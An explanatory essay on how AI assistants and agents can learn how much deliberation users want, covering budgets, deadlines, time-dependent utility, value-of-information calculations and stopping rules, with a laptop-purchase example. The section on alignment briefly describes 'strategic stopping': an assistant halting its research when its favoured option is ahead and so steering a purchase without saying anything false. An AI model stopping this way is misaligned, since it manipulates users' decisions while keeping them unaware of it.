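# How AI Assistants Can Learn and Respect How Much Deliberation Users Want

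## What it means to have a preference about deliberation

Deliberation is the reasoning, searching and checking between a question and a decision. A person who asks an AI assistant a question leaves part of this work to the assistant and does the rest alone. A user's *deliberation preference* is what they want from this process, apart from what they want from the answer: how deep it goes, how much time and money it may use, where it stops, and who decides that.

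Preferences about deliberation used to matter little because exchanges with a chatbot are mostly short. They matter more with *agents*, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a file editor. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents working on their own for minutes or hours. In that time, an agent can easily do far more or far less than its user wanted.

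A user who asks an assistant which of two laptops to buy may have a preference about the answer, such as wanting the better laptop, and also about the process, such as wanting the assistant to spend at most ten minutes and ask before continuing. An assistant can satisfy either preference without the other. It might name the better laptop after an hour of unrequested research, or name the wrong one after nine minutes. A preference concerns the process if the user would mind a change in how the assistant reached its recommendation, even if the recommendation stayed the same.

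Preferences about how deeply or how long an assistant deliberates are largely preferences about the answer. People want a good answer soon, and "ten minutes at most" expresses how they trade quality against waiting. But users can also care about the process itself. A user who wanted to be asked before the assistant went on may mind not being asked, even if the assistant stopped exactly where she would have stopped it. And some people want to do part of the thinking themselves, perhaps because they will have to defend the choice to someone else.

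Experiments on agents can leave out the user's preferences about deliberation. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents built on 17 language models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Some runs included a description of the user, such as that they had a tight budget or distrusted expert recommendations, but no description covered how long the agent should look. Every run ended when the agent put a product in the cart or had taken ten actions. This is a *stopping rule*, which determines whether an agent continues or stops based on what it has found and how much effort it has used so far. The experimenters set the rule without input from the imagined user, which was reasonable for their purpose.

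### The four parts

Depth is how thoroughly the assistant works, including how many sources it reads and whether it checks a claim before repeating it. Two users may want the laptop with the longer battery life, but one is happy with the manufacturer's figure while the other wants independent tests, and an explanation if the tests disagree.

The budget is the most that the user will spend, in minutes and in money. Someone whose train leaves in ten minutes has a different budget from someone buying for next term, though both may want the same machine. *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, a timing study of two OpenAI models and a research agent, found that web search often takes up most of the wait, while the final answer uses most of the tokens, the chunks of text by which providers charge. A limit on minutes is therefore a poor way to limit spending. The *cost of delay* is what the user loses,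 even within the budget, for each further unit of time before the answer arrives. This loss need not be constant. A person may not care whether an answer takes two minutes or nine, but have no use for it at eleven.

A user's stopping point is the condition under which the work has gone far enough. It differs from a budget, because a user who allows an hour doesn't necessarily want the whole hour used. One shopper wants the search to end at the first laptop that meets her list, while another with the same list wants to see every laptop that meets it. The condition can also be an event outside the work. In *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a user on his way to bed tells the agent not to stop until he wakes up, and it works for eight hours. An agent can also cut its own plan short. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort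 level in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that plans to check three possible causes of a bug, finds the bug on the first check, and skips the other two. Most programmers would be glad of that, but one who suspected a second bug would have wanted all three checks.

The remaining part of the preference is authority, meaning who may end the work and who may extend it. Two users might both be content with twenty minutes, but one wants the assistant to come back when it has finished, and the other wants it to ask at minute ten whether to continue. The power to extend the work and the power to end it can also belong to different parties. For example, experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let the agent continue on its own but kept the power to stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let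 it act without any step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops).

Developers hold some of this authority too. OpenAI describes a chain of command in its Model Spec, a rulebook for how models should behave, that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests that developers tell the agent to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. Ten more minutes of reading on the same question is arguably none of these, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would keep reading when some users wanted a say.

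### How an assistant spends the time

A language model, the program at the core of an assistant, produces text one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. Current models often write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI puts the amount at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Developers who build on its models pay for this reasoning without seeing it. They can cap the total, but a model may hit the cap while it is still reasoning. The developer then pays without getting even an *interim result*, a usable answer that arrives while the investigation can still continue.

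A model can't find out what a laptop costs today by reasoning alone, so it makes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool, such as a web search, and includes the search terms. The software around the model runs the search and returns the result, and the model then either calls another tool or answers. An agent mostly repeats this loop. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent, used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. An agent may also give parts of the job to sub-agents that work at the same time, which tends to shorten the wait, though each sub-agent uses its own tokens.

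How long the loop runs depends partly on *reasoning effort*, a setting that makes a model think more or less before it answers. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask for context than to use tokens finding it. Because the setting changes depth, budget and authority together, a user who wants deep work with frequent questions can't get both by adjusting it alone.

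Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers, describes the effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It also notes that the effort level barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so developers need separate controls for shorter answers and less work. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests that developers who want less reasoning add "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message, but warns that in the company's own tests the phrase did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

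### How long the work runs

Much of this work is still quick. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. For the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells developers to expect single requests on hard tasks to take many minutes and autonomous runs to take hours, and its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* mentions tasks that take days.

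Johnston and colleagues instead measured the total time that all of a person's agents ran in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day, which was possible only because they ran several agents at once. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they have no usage limits and know the models well. Outside the company, daily totals were substantially lower, and about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

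Long runs also make it harder for users to tell where things stand, and so to stop the assistant at the right moment. By default, Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates than Claude Fable 5 during long stretches of tool use. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* acknowledges that users see the agent "go quiet for minutes at a time".

### Two laptops

Shopping is a convenient test case because the interface already offers a choice between quick and slow work. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that takes a request, such as one for a gaming laptop under $1,000, asks clarifying questions, researches products for a few minutes and then delivers a buyer's guide. Users can guide the research while it runs by marking products as "Not interested" or "More like this". For checking a price, OpenAI recommends the ordinary quick reply instead.

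A simplified version of that situation allows exact reasoning. A user must choose between laptop A and laptop B. After subtracting each laptop's price, the better choice is worth $200 more to her than the other. After a first look, the assistant is 70% confident that A is better. This confidence is well calibrated, meaning that A would turn out better in about seventy of a hundred situations like this one.

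The assistant can keep checking, and each check takes ten minutes. Whichever laptop is better, a check points to it 80% of the time and to the worse one 20% of the time. Each check uses new evidence, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely.

A user's deliberation preference covers how much ten minutes matter to her and whether the assistant may start another check without asking. None of these numbers includes that information. Imagine two people who face the same laptops, the same $200 and the same 70%. One is standing in a shop that is about to close. The other is at home, has all weekend and likes comparing laptops. They agree on what a good answer would be, but an assistant that treated them alike would serve at least one of them badly. Another check is worth making if its value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before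 making it, outweighs the burden of the check on that particular person.

### Why this is a question of alignment

Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what people want, which often includes more than they say in a request. The laptop user asked only which machine to buy. If an assistant takes two hours and spends a good deal of her money on checks before naming the right one, it has fully met that request, but it has used her time and money in a way she would have refused.

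A user can spell out some of what she wants in advance, but not all of it. As Cherep and colleagues observe, someone who had to specify every detail of a task might as well do it without the assistant, so the assistant has to fill in what she leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a response should meet even though the user might not think to mention them. Its example is a programmer who doesn't want the code switched to another language. How long to work seems to be a similar standard, but it is harder to guess. Nearly every programmer wants to stay in the same language, while a shopper at closing time wants the assistant to be quick and one with a free weekend wants it to take its time.

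For a 45-second turn, a preference about deliberation is arguably just a matter of usability. The evidence of widespread harm is also thin. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause, 17% fell under "slow, hanging, or excessive" and 7% came from users who already had enough help to go on alone. Interruptions are themselves uncommon, and a hanging program is often just a fault. But the usability view gets weaker as runs get longer, because eight hours of work, or several agents spending at once, can cost significant money. Usability also doesn't cover the question of authority, because a user can lose the power to decide in a short turn as easily as in a long run.

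Users can see afterwards when an assistant has wasted their time and money, but they may not notice when it has stopped deliberating too early. Suppose a user wanted to keep comparing options, and the assistant reports with 70% confidence that she should buy A. Even if everything in the report is true, she may never learn that another ten minutes could have changed the recommendation. If the assistant stopped at that moment because A was ahead, it engaged in strategic stopping and steered her purchase without telling her anything false.

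## Writing the preference down

Judging whether an assistant stopped too early requires knowing how much deliberation its user wanted. For the assistant to act on that preference, someone has to express it in a form that software can apply. The main candidates are a fixed budget, a hard deadline, a penalty for each minute of delay, a required level of confidence, a required coverage ("read every document") and a right to be consulted. Each captures part of what a user wants but leads to bad stopping decisions on some tasks.

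OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a partial example of how to write the preference down. It requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", and suggests storing this as a record with fields such as latest_time, max_cost and allowed_tools, plus a free-text field, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. When a user asks for a business trip to London, the assistant, before booking anything, proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. The named fields can hold a budget and a deadline, but a wish like "keep going until you're fairly sure" would have to go in the free-text field, which is much harder to enforce.

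### Budgets and deadlines

A fixed budget records how many minutes, dollars or tokens the user can spare, and it is easy to check because software can count all three. It works well for batches of similar tasks, such as sorting a thousand customer emails.

A budget sets the same cap however much depends on the answer. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per question, an assistant may use as many to choose a film as to check whether two medicines are safe together. A budget also doesn't require the assistant to stop once it has the answer. And the time or money may run out just before a decisive check that most users would gladly have approved. In that case, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user that a broader scope would substantially improve the result and to ask for approval.

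A hard deadline specifies when the assistant must answer rather than how much it may deliberate. It suits tasks where the answer stops being useful after an outside event, such as a meeting. These tasks need methods that "compute the best answers they can in the time they have available" (Dean and Boddy, 1988). A method that produces nothing until it finishes is risky because it may have no answer by the deadline.

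Engineers of real-time computer systems traditionally model a deadline as a step function, in which a result has a value of 1 up to the deadline and 0 after it. The guide *Time/Utility Functions* argues that this is a special case. A late result usually keeps some value, as when a parent arrives late to collect a child from school, and sometimes its value is negative. If a user's soft 3:00 deadline is recorded as hard, the assistant may discard a nearly finished answer at 3:01 that she could still have used at 3:05.

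### Utility that depends on time

A more general form drops the limit and gives the value of every outcome at every time. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, which dates from 1997, write it as u(A, H, t). Here u is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person, A is the action they take, H is the true state of the world, and t is the delay before they act. Since the true state is usually uncertain, the assistant weights each possible state by its probability given the evidence E:

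expected utility of A at time t = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t), summed over the possible states H

In the laptop example, there are two actions (buy A or buy B) and two states (A is better or B is better). Suppose the worse laptop is worth exactly its price to the user, so she gains nothing by buying it, while buying the better one gains her $200. With 70% confidence that A is better, the expected utility of buying at once is 0.7 × $200 = $140 for A and 0.3 × $200 = $60 for B.

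The last part of the preference is how these values fall with delay. Horvitz's doctoral thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), defines some standard shapes. Under *urgency*, the value keeps falling as the delay grows. If the user loses $1 a minute, the $140 becomes $130 after ten minutes and $120 after twenty. Under a *deadline*, the value holds until a certain moment and then drops sharply. If the shop closes in 25 minutes, the purchase is worth $140 at minute 24 and nothing at minute 26. Under an *uncertain deadline*, the user knows only a probability distribution for that moment. If the shop is equally likely to close at any minute in the next hour, there is a five in six chance that it is still open after ten minutes, so the expected value falls from $140 to about $117.

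Horvitz also combined the shapes. With an urgent deadline, an answer loses value as time passes, and there is also a final cut-off. With delayed urgency, the answer keeps its full value at first and then starts to lose it, as when a user is at lunch for twenty minutes and then sits waiting.

Horvitz and Seiver summarise the loss from waiting in one number, the *expected cost of delayed action*. It is the expected utility of the best action now, minus the expected utility of the best action at time t. For the laptop user it comes to:

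| Delay | Urgency at $1 a minute | Deadline at minute 25 | Unknown deadline within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10 | $0 | $23 |
| 20 minutes | $20 | $0 | $47 |
| 30 minutes | $30 | $140 | $70 |

Both terms use the same evidence, so the number includes only the value lost by waiting. Calculating when to stop also requires weighing that loss against the value of what the assistant learns in the meantime. The number is too low if the user will make a poor choice later, because it is calculated using the best action at both times.

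Interim results have a value when the deadline is uncertain that they lack when there is plenty of time. Suppose the laptop user won't buy without a recommendation, and there is a one in three chance that the shop closes between minute 10 and minute 30. The assistant could report only at minute 30, or also name A at minute 10. By the reasoning in Horvitz's thesis, the early report is worth a third of $140, or about $47, even if the final report would also have named A.

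The state H belongs in the formula because an unlikely state may be the reason to hurry. Horvitz and Seiver worked with trauma surgeons on a model to help paramedics decide which patients to move first. In one case, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But the model also gave a 10% probability to bleeding inside the skull, in which case immediate transport would help. A system that considered only the most likely diagnosis would have missed this benefit.

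### What a second costs in an emergency

To use this general form, someone has to supply the numbers. Horvitz and Rutledge did so for emergency medicine in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013, work dating from 1991). They built on Protos, a program that calculates the probability of a diagnosis and determines how long to keep calculating before recommending a treatment.

In their method, a person imagines having an acute illness and receiving treatment at time t. They compare this with a gamble on a cure that would remove the illness instantly but has probability p of killing them immediately and painlessly. The interviewer looks for the p at which the person finds the two options equally good. The worse it is to get the treatment at time t, the higher the risk of death the person will accept to avoid it. Repeating the question for later times shows how the acceptable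 risk grows, which measures how much worse delay makes the outcome.

Horvitz and Rutledge measure the harm of delayed treatment in *micromorts*, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. In an invented example, someone would accept a 2% risk of such a death to avoid an illness if it were treated immediately, and a 2.06% risk if treatment came a minute later. The delay raises the acceptable risk by 0.06 percentage points, or 600 micromorts, which is 10 micromorts a second. They call this rate the micromort flux.

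A price per micromort turns the rate into money. At $2 per micromort, each second in the example costs $20. The conversion comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard and works only for small risks. Horvitz explains that in Howard's model, people pay in proportion to the risk when it is below about one in a thousand, but beyond some higher risk, no sum would persuade them to accept it.

Nobody can answer the question for every second, so Horvitz and Rutledge fitted curves to the answers. The outcome loses the same amount of utility each second on a linear curve, and the same fraction of its remaining utility on an exponential one. Rutledge, who provided the emergency-medicine expertise, also supplied rules for adjusting the loss to a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Without this information, Protos used a default.

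In one of their cases, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or a shortage of blood volume. Heart failure calls for removing fluid and low blood volume calls for adding it, so the wrong treatment could kill the patient. In the first version of the case, the value of correctly treating heart failure fell by about 0.1% for each second of delay. Protos calculated for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure, at which point no further calculation could have changed the recommendation. In the second version, the patient's blood pressure was lower and the value fell by about 0.8% a second. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, when further calculation could still have changed it. At the higher rate, 115 seconds of calculation would have lost about 60% of the value of the correct treatment, compared with about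 21% for 30 seconds.

Delay can also change which action is best. Horvitz gives the example of a patient who may be in respiratory failure, with outcomes scored from 0 (immediate death) to 1 (life as it was before the incident). If the patient is in failure, using a ventilator scores 0.4 and not using one scores 0.05. If not, using a ventilator scores 0.7 and not using one scores 1. The ventilator is therefore the better choice when the probability of failure is above 46%. But suppose that delay cuts the 0.4 to 0.2. The threshold rises to 67%, so a patient with a 55% probability of failure should have gone on the ventilator earlier but now should not, even though the probability hasn't changed. A fixed penalty per minute can't represent this, because it lowers every outcome's score equally and doesn't change their order.

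One weakness of the method is that the numbers came from one physician, who was also an author, and not from patients. Horvitz concedes in the thesis that doctors generally guess what their patients prefer. Horvitz and Rutledge also found that small changes in the rate of loss sometimes changed the treatment Protos recommended, and that a faster loss could even make the program deliberate for longer. Asking users to consider a gamble with death would be too much for a question about laptops, but an assistant could still ask what they would give up to have the same answer sooner.

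### One price for every minute

Most tasks don't justify a full utility function, so the obvious simplification is a single cost per minute of delay. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a version of this to choose between language models. They add up the dollar cost of producing an answer and a price for each second of waiting, for an error, and for giving no answer, then pick the model with the lowest expected total. For medical note-taking, they suggest over $100 per error and $1 per minute of waiting. For product search in an online shop, an error might cost only $1, but every extra tenth of a second is expensive because customers leave.

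A price on errors reflects how much a task matters, which a token budget can't do. Zellinger and Thomson compared six models on hard mathematics problems. When waiting was free, the models that reason before answering were the more economical choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Those models are now old and the thresholds will have changed, but a thousandfold difference between them means that an assistant can hardly choose its effort sensibly without knowing the price of the user's time.

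The "user" in this framework is the organisation that deploys the model, so the prices reflect that organisation's losses. Zellinger and Thomson derive a figure of $333 for an error in medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts, so it estimates the provider's cost. A misdiagnosed patient would presumably put the cost much higher.

A cost rate suits open-ended work with no natural end, especially when some tasks matter far more than others. But it works well only if the rate is accurate. In an example from *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990), doubling the cost of delay cuts the ideal reasoning time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, so a user who sets her rate at twice its true value could get about a quarter of the thinking she needed.

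An average value for a user's time, even if correct, doesn't account for deadlines, so the preference sometimes needs to include both. Suppose a user's time is worth $1 a minute and a ten-minute check would improve her decision by $20. At 2:55 the check seems worth its $10 cost, but she needs the answer for a meeting at 3:00 and the check won't finish until 3:05.

A flat rate also assumes that the loss from delay is the same whatever is at stake. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987, considers a discount instead, which multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that shrinks over time. At a discount of 5% per ten minutes, a ten-minute delay costs $7 on a $140 decision and $700 on a $14,000 one. A discount seems right when delay spoils the opportunity, as with a falling offer, and wrong when the user loses only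 time. In Horvitz's medical example, a steeper discount also changed the best method of calculation from one that was more precise in the long run to one that improved faster at the start.

### Confidence, coverage and consultation

Users can specify how confident the assistant should be instead of how much effort it should spend, for example by asking it to continue until it is 90% sure. The assistant then finishes easy questions quickly and works longer on hard ones, which is often what people want. This approach suits questions that more evidence can settle and where errors have serious consequences.

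The record doesn't limit how much work the assistant may do to reach the target confidence, so on an unanswerable question the work never ends. If both laptops came out last week, searching won't show which one lasts longer. Even on an answerable question, ten reviews that all repeat the manufacturer's figure should count as roughly one. The assistant also estimates its own confidence, so an overconfident assistant will stop too soon.

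The natural fix is to let the assistant say that it can't tell. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) studies systems that pass a question from small, cheap models to large, expensive ones. Letting the earlier models decline a question, instead of only the last one, made the systems decline 4.1% more often on average, but cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. Small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so declining early can avoid an expensive attempt that would also have failed.

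A confidence target can also be stricter than the decision requires. In Horvitz's ventilator example, a doctor who knows that the probability of failure is between 55% and 70% should already choose the ventilator, because the whole range is above the 46% threshold. An assistant told to reach 90% confidence would keep calculating while the patient got worse.

Required coverage, such as reading all twelve contracts in a folder, is useful when missing one item would be serious or when the user must later show that the search was complete. It prevents the assistant from stopping at the first success, so it would have suited the programmer who suspected a second bug. It doesn't account for relevance, so the assistant has to read a two-line cover letter as well as a signed agreement. It also needs a finite list, unlike "Read every review on the web". Even with a finite list, an assistant may meet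 the requirement by skimming.

A right to be consulted records who has the authority to decide, which the other forms leave out. It suits tasks where the user will know what she wants only after seeing the first findings. But it doesn't tell the assistant how much work to do between questions, and it works badly when the user is away. An agent that needs approval at midnight from someone who is asleep must either wait until morning or go ahead without permission. OpenAI also warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. It therefore requires every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must work under the same terms.

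### When two forms disagree

A user may not notice which form an assistant is applying, because two forms can produce the same behaviour for a while. Suppose one version of the laptop assistant has a ten-minute budget and another must reach 90% confidence. Both start with 70% confidence in A and run one ten-minute check. If the check favours A, which happens 62% of the time, confidence rises to just over 90% and both stop.

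The next week the user is choosing between two phones, with the same numbers, but this time the check goes against the favourite, leaving 63% confidence in the other phone. The version with the budget stops and recommends that phone. The version with the target needs at least two more checks, or another twenty minutes. The user could not have learned from the first purchase which version she had, or that she would need to choose between them.

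Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain regularity conditions, every set of prices for waiting and errors corresponds to a set of limits on them, and either description selects the same system. These limits apply to averages over many questions, so a company that handles a million queries may not care whether it writes down a price or a limit. The choice still matters to one person with one decision, because a limit on the average wait doesn't protect them from a very long wait today.

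A good record often has to combine several kinds of instruction, such as "read all twelve contracts, finish by three o'clock, and ask before spending more than $20." It also has to specify which instruction takes priority if they conflict. If the assistant has read only nine contracts by 2:55, a user who needs something to say in a three o'clock meeting wants the findings from those nine and the names of the other three, but a user who is about to sign all twelve would rather wait until the assistant has read them all.

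## Calculating when to stop investigating

The assistant can learn from a written preference how much the user values her time, but not whether to make the next check. To decide that, it has to estimate how much the check would improve her choice and compare that with the value of the time she would spend waiting. Statisticians and AI researchers worked out the method decades ago, and the laptop example is simple enough to calculate by hand.

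### What one check is worth

The user is about to buy laptop A, which has a 70% chance of being the better machine. If it isn't, she loses $200, so her expected loss from buying now is 30% of $200, or $60. No investigation could be worth more than $60 to her, because even certainty would only eliminate that expected loss.

A check points to A 62% of the time. This includes the 56% of all cases where A is better and the check is right, and the 6% where B is better and the check is wrong. She buys A whenever the check points to it, so she is wrong in that 6%. The other 38% of the time the check points to B, which makes B the better bet, so she should switch. A is still better in some of these cases, which make up 14% of all cases, and she will be wrong in those too. Her total risk of buying the wrong laptop falls from 30% to 20%, and her expected loss falls from $60 to $40.

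The check's value of information is therefore $20. In general:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now

A check has value only if some result would change what the user buys. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, that value can't be negative, because she can ignore the result. This check takes ten minutes and offers a $20 improvement. A user who loses $1 a minute by waiting should have it done, since she loses only $10. At $3 a minute she would lose $30, so she should buy A now.

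An assistant can also improve a decision by thinking longer about evidence it already has. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *value of computation*, from 1991, covers this case and subtracts the cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[value of the best action given b′] − value of the best action given b − cost(c)

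c is a step of reasoning, b is what the assistant believes now, and b′ is what it will believe after the step. E averages over the possible b′, because the assistant can't know in advance what it will conclude. If a check counts as one step, its value of computation for the laptop user is $160 − $140 − $10 = $10 at $1 a minute, and $160 − $140 − $30 = −$10 at $3 a minute. The assistant should take the step with the highest value of computation, and stop and act when no step has a positive value.

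### Looking more than one check ahead

What the next check is worth depends on what the earlier ones found:

| What the assistant believes | Expected loss from buying now | Value of one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for A (the start) | $60 | $20 |
| 90% for A (after one check for A) | $19 | $0 |
| 63% for B (after one check for B) | $74 | $34 |
| 87% for B (after two checks for B) | $25 | $0 |

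Suppose the first check agrees with A, and confidence in A rises to about 90%. A second check can't change the purchase, because a result favoring B would only bring that confidence back to 70%. By this calculation, the assistant should stop even if the user doesn't mind waiting.

But two more checks could change the purchase. Both will point to B about 10% of the time, and B is then the better bet. Being able to switch in those cases is worth about $5. The twenty minutes of checking costs $4 for a user who loses 20 cents a minute, so making both checks is worthwhile even though a single check is worth nothing. If the assistant may keep checking as long as the results justify it, further checking is worthwhile for anyone who loses less than about 73 cents a minute.

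*Selecting Computations* (2012) calls the one-step calculation the myopic policy and notes that it tends to stop too early, since it often takes more than one computation to change one's mind. The paper also proves that whenever the myopic policy favours another computation, so does the best possible policy, which can always choose to compute once and then stop. An assistant that looks one step ahead will therefore never continue when, by its own estimates, it should have stopped, but it may stop when the user would have waited for a better choice.

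The same mistake can happen before any checking. At $2.20 a minute, the first check costs $22 but is worth only $20 on its own, so the one-step rule rejects it. But if the check points to B, a follow-up would be worth $34 and cost another $22. Including that possible gain makes the first check worth making.

If the first check counts against machine A, the user's expected loss rises from $60 to $74. The check hasn't harmed her, because without it she would have bought A, which now looks 63% likely to be the wrong machine. With more at stake, the next check is worth making even at $3 a minute, although the first check wasn't worth making at that price.

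### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald solved a general version of this problem in the 1940s. His method takes observations one at a time, instead of fixing their number in advance, and stops when the evidence for either hypothesis passes a threshold.

In the laptop case, a check is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each check that favors A multiplies the odds on A by four, and each check that favors B divides them by four. The odds start at 7 to 3, and one check favoring A raises them to 28 to 3, or about 90%. Only the difference between the number of checks favoring A and the number favoring B matters, so five for A and four for B leave the assistant as confident as one for A.

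The best thresholds depend on the cost of delay. Working through the possible sequences of results shows that, at $1 a minute, the assistant should keep checking until its confidence reaches about 90% for A or 87% for B. The user then waits 16 minutes on average, which costs her $16, and her expected loss from a wrong purchase is $21. Her total expected cost is $37, compared with $50 for making exactly one check and $60 for buying at once.

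A fixed confidence target works well only if it is based on an accurate estimate of what each minute costs the user. "Continue until you're 90% sure" suits a user who loses $1 a minute. A user who loses $3 a minute should buy at 70%, and one who loses 20 cents a minute should go on past 90%.

These calculations depend on knowing how reliable the checks are and on the checks' errors being independent, so reviews that copy one another can't be counted as separate checks.

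### Answers that improve gradually

Some work is less like a series of checks and more like drafting, where the answer gets a little better with every minute. Horvitz and Breese model its quality after t seconds as 1 − exp(−kt), where 1 is a perfect answer and k is the speed of improvement. With a constant cost of delay c, the user's net benefit is:

1 − exp(−kt) − ct

One more second improves the answer by roughly k × exp(−kt), which shrinks as t grows. The best time to stop is when this gain has fallen to c, which gives:

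t* = −ln(c/k) / k

With k = 0.1, doubling c from 0.04 to 0.08 cuts the investigation time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, as in the earlier example, and reduces the net benefit from 0.23 to 0.02. Once c reaches k, even one second of investigation has a negative net benefit, so the assistant should answer immediately.

Changing k, the speed of improvement, in either direction can shorten the best time. With c at 0.04, the best time is 9.16 seconds when k is 0.1. It drops to 4.46 seconds when k is 0.05, because such slow improvement soon stops being worth the time, and to 5.76 seconds when k is 0.4, because the work finishes sooner. The common advice to spend longer on harder questions is therefore right only up to a point, and an assistant that is making little progress should often give up early.

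*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses the same logic, weighing the expected gain from one more unit of deliberation against the resources it takes. It notes that a person who fails quickly may have judged that more work had little value. It also proposes an experiment to measure the gain for language models. The experiment would run the same model on the same question with randomly assigned token budgets and record how often it is right at each, giving the kind of data needed to estimate k rather than guess it.

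The formula sets the stopping time in advance and does not adjust it for results found along the way. That suits steady refinement better than research, where one result can determine whether the next check is worth $34 or nothing. The formula also assumes that returns diminish from the first second.

### Planning the work takes time too

The user also has to wait while the assistant works out when to stop. Horvitz and Breese count the time spent doing the task, planning how to do it, and calculating how much planning to do. In their example, the stopping calculation takes 0.01 seconds. If it took more than about 0.27 seconds in the urgent case, where c is 0.08, it would cancel out the benefit of thinking. An assistant could first calculate whether the stopping calculation is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

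They avoid the regress by solving the equations beforehand, so that the assistant only has to insert a few numbers, which takes a small and constant amount of time. Planning the work, by contrast, can deserve a large share of the total time if it makes the rest faster. For example, a minute spent finding out which reviewers ran their own battery tests can save ten minutes of reading the others.

Some planning problems are also computationally hard. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has until 5 am to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given amount of computing time on each city. With five hours, one best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend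 all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. Because one extra hour can change the whole plan, the company can't rely on finding the best plan by adding to a shorter one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Not knowing what a test will show also makes it hard to choose tests. In their second example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig, and has five units of time for tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, which is worth more, and otherwise for copper. Choosing the first test in such problems is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one test with two outcomes. An assistant that has an hour to compare twelve laptops faces much the same problem. Choosing tests to find out which of several situations one is in, as a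 doctor does when diagnosing a patient, is PSPACE-hard in general, and researchers believe PSPACE contains problems harder than any in NP.

These results concern the worst case. With two laptops and one kind of check, there are only a few states to consider, so the best rule is easy to find. Dividing time between problems is also easy if time spent on each one brings diminishing returns from the start, but Conitzer and Sandholm observe that many methods begin with a setup phase in which nothing improves.

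In practice, designers approximate the best stopping rule. They can have a program look only one step ahead and accept that it will sometimes stop too early, or have it learn a good policy from experience, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) does. They can also look for tasks whose structure makes the best rule simple.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, found such a task. A language model writes a program, receives a score from 0 to 1 for correctness, speed and memory use, and tries again, always keeping the best version so far. With a score of x, the value of the situation is the larger of two quantities:

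V(x) = max( g(x), −c + E[V(x′)] )

Stopping gives g(x), the worth of a program with that score. Continuing subtracts c from the value and leads to a new best score x′, and then the same choice arises again. Because V appears on both sides, the equation includes all later rounds and avoids the one-step error.

When three models ran for ten rounds on 50 tasks, most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose at a steady rate. If a higher score always leaves less to gain, the best rule is provably a single threshold that stays the same in every round, and looking one step ahead is enough. The laptop case differs because confidence can fall and reverse the decision, whereas a saved program never gets worse. On 50 new tasks, the threshold beat every fixed number of rounds from one to six and an earlier adaptive method for all three models.

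### Teaching a model to stop reasoning

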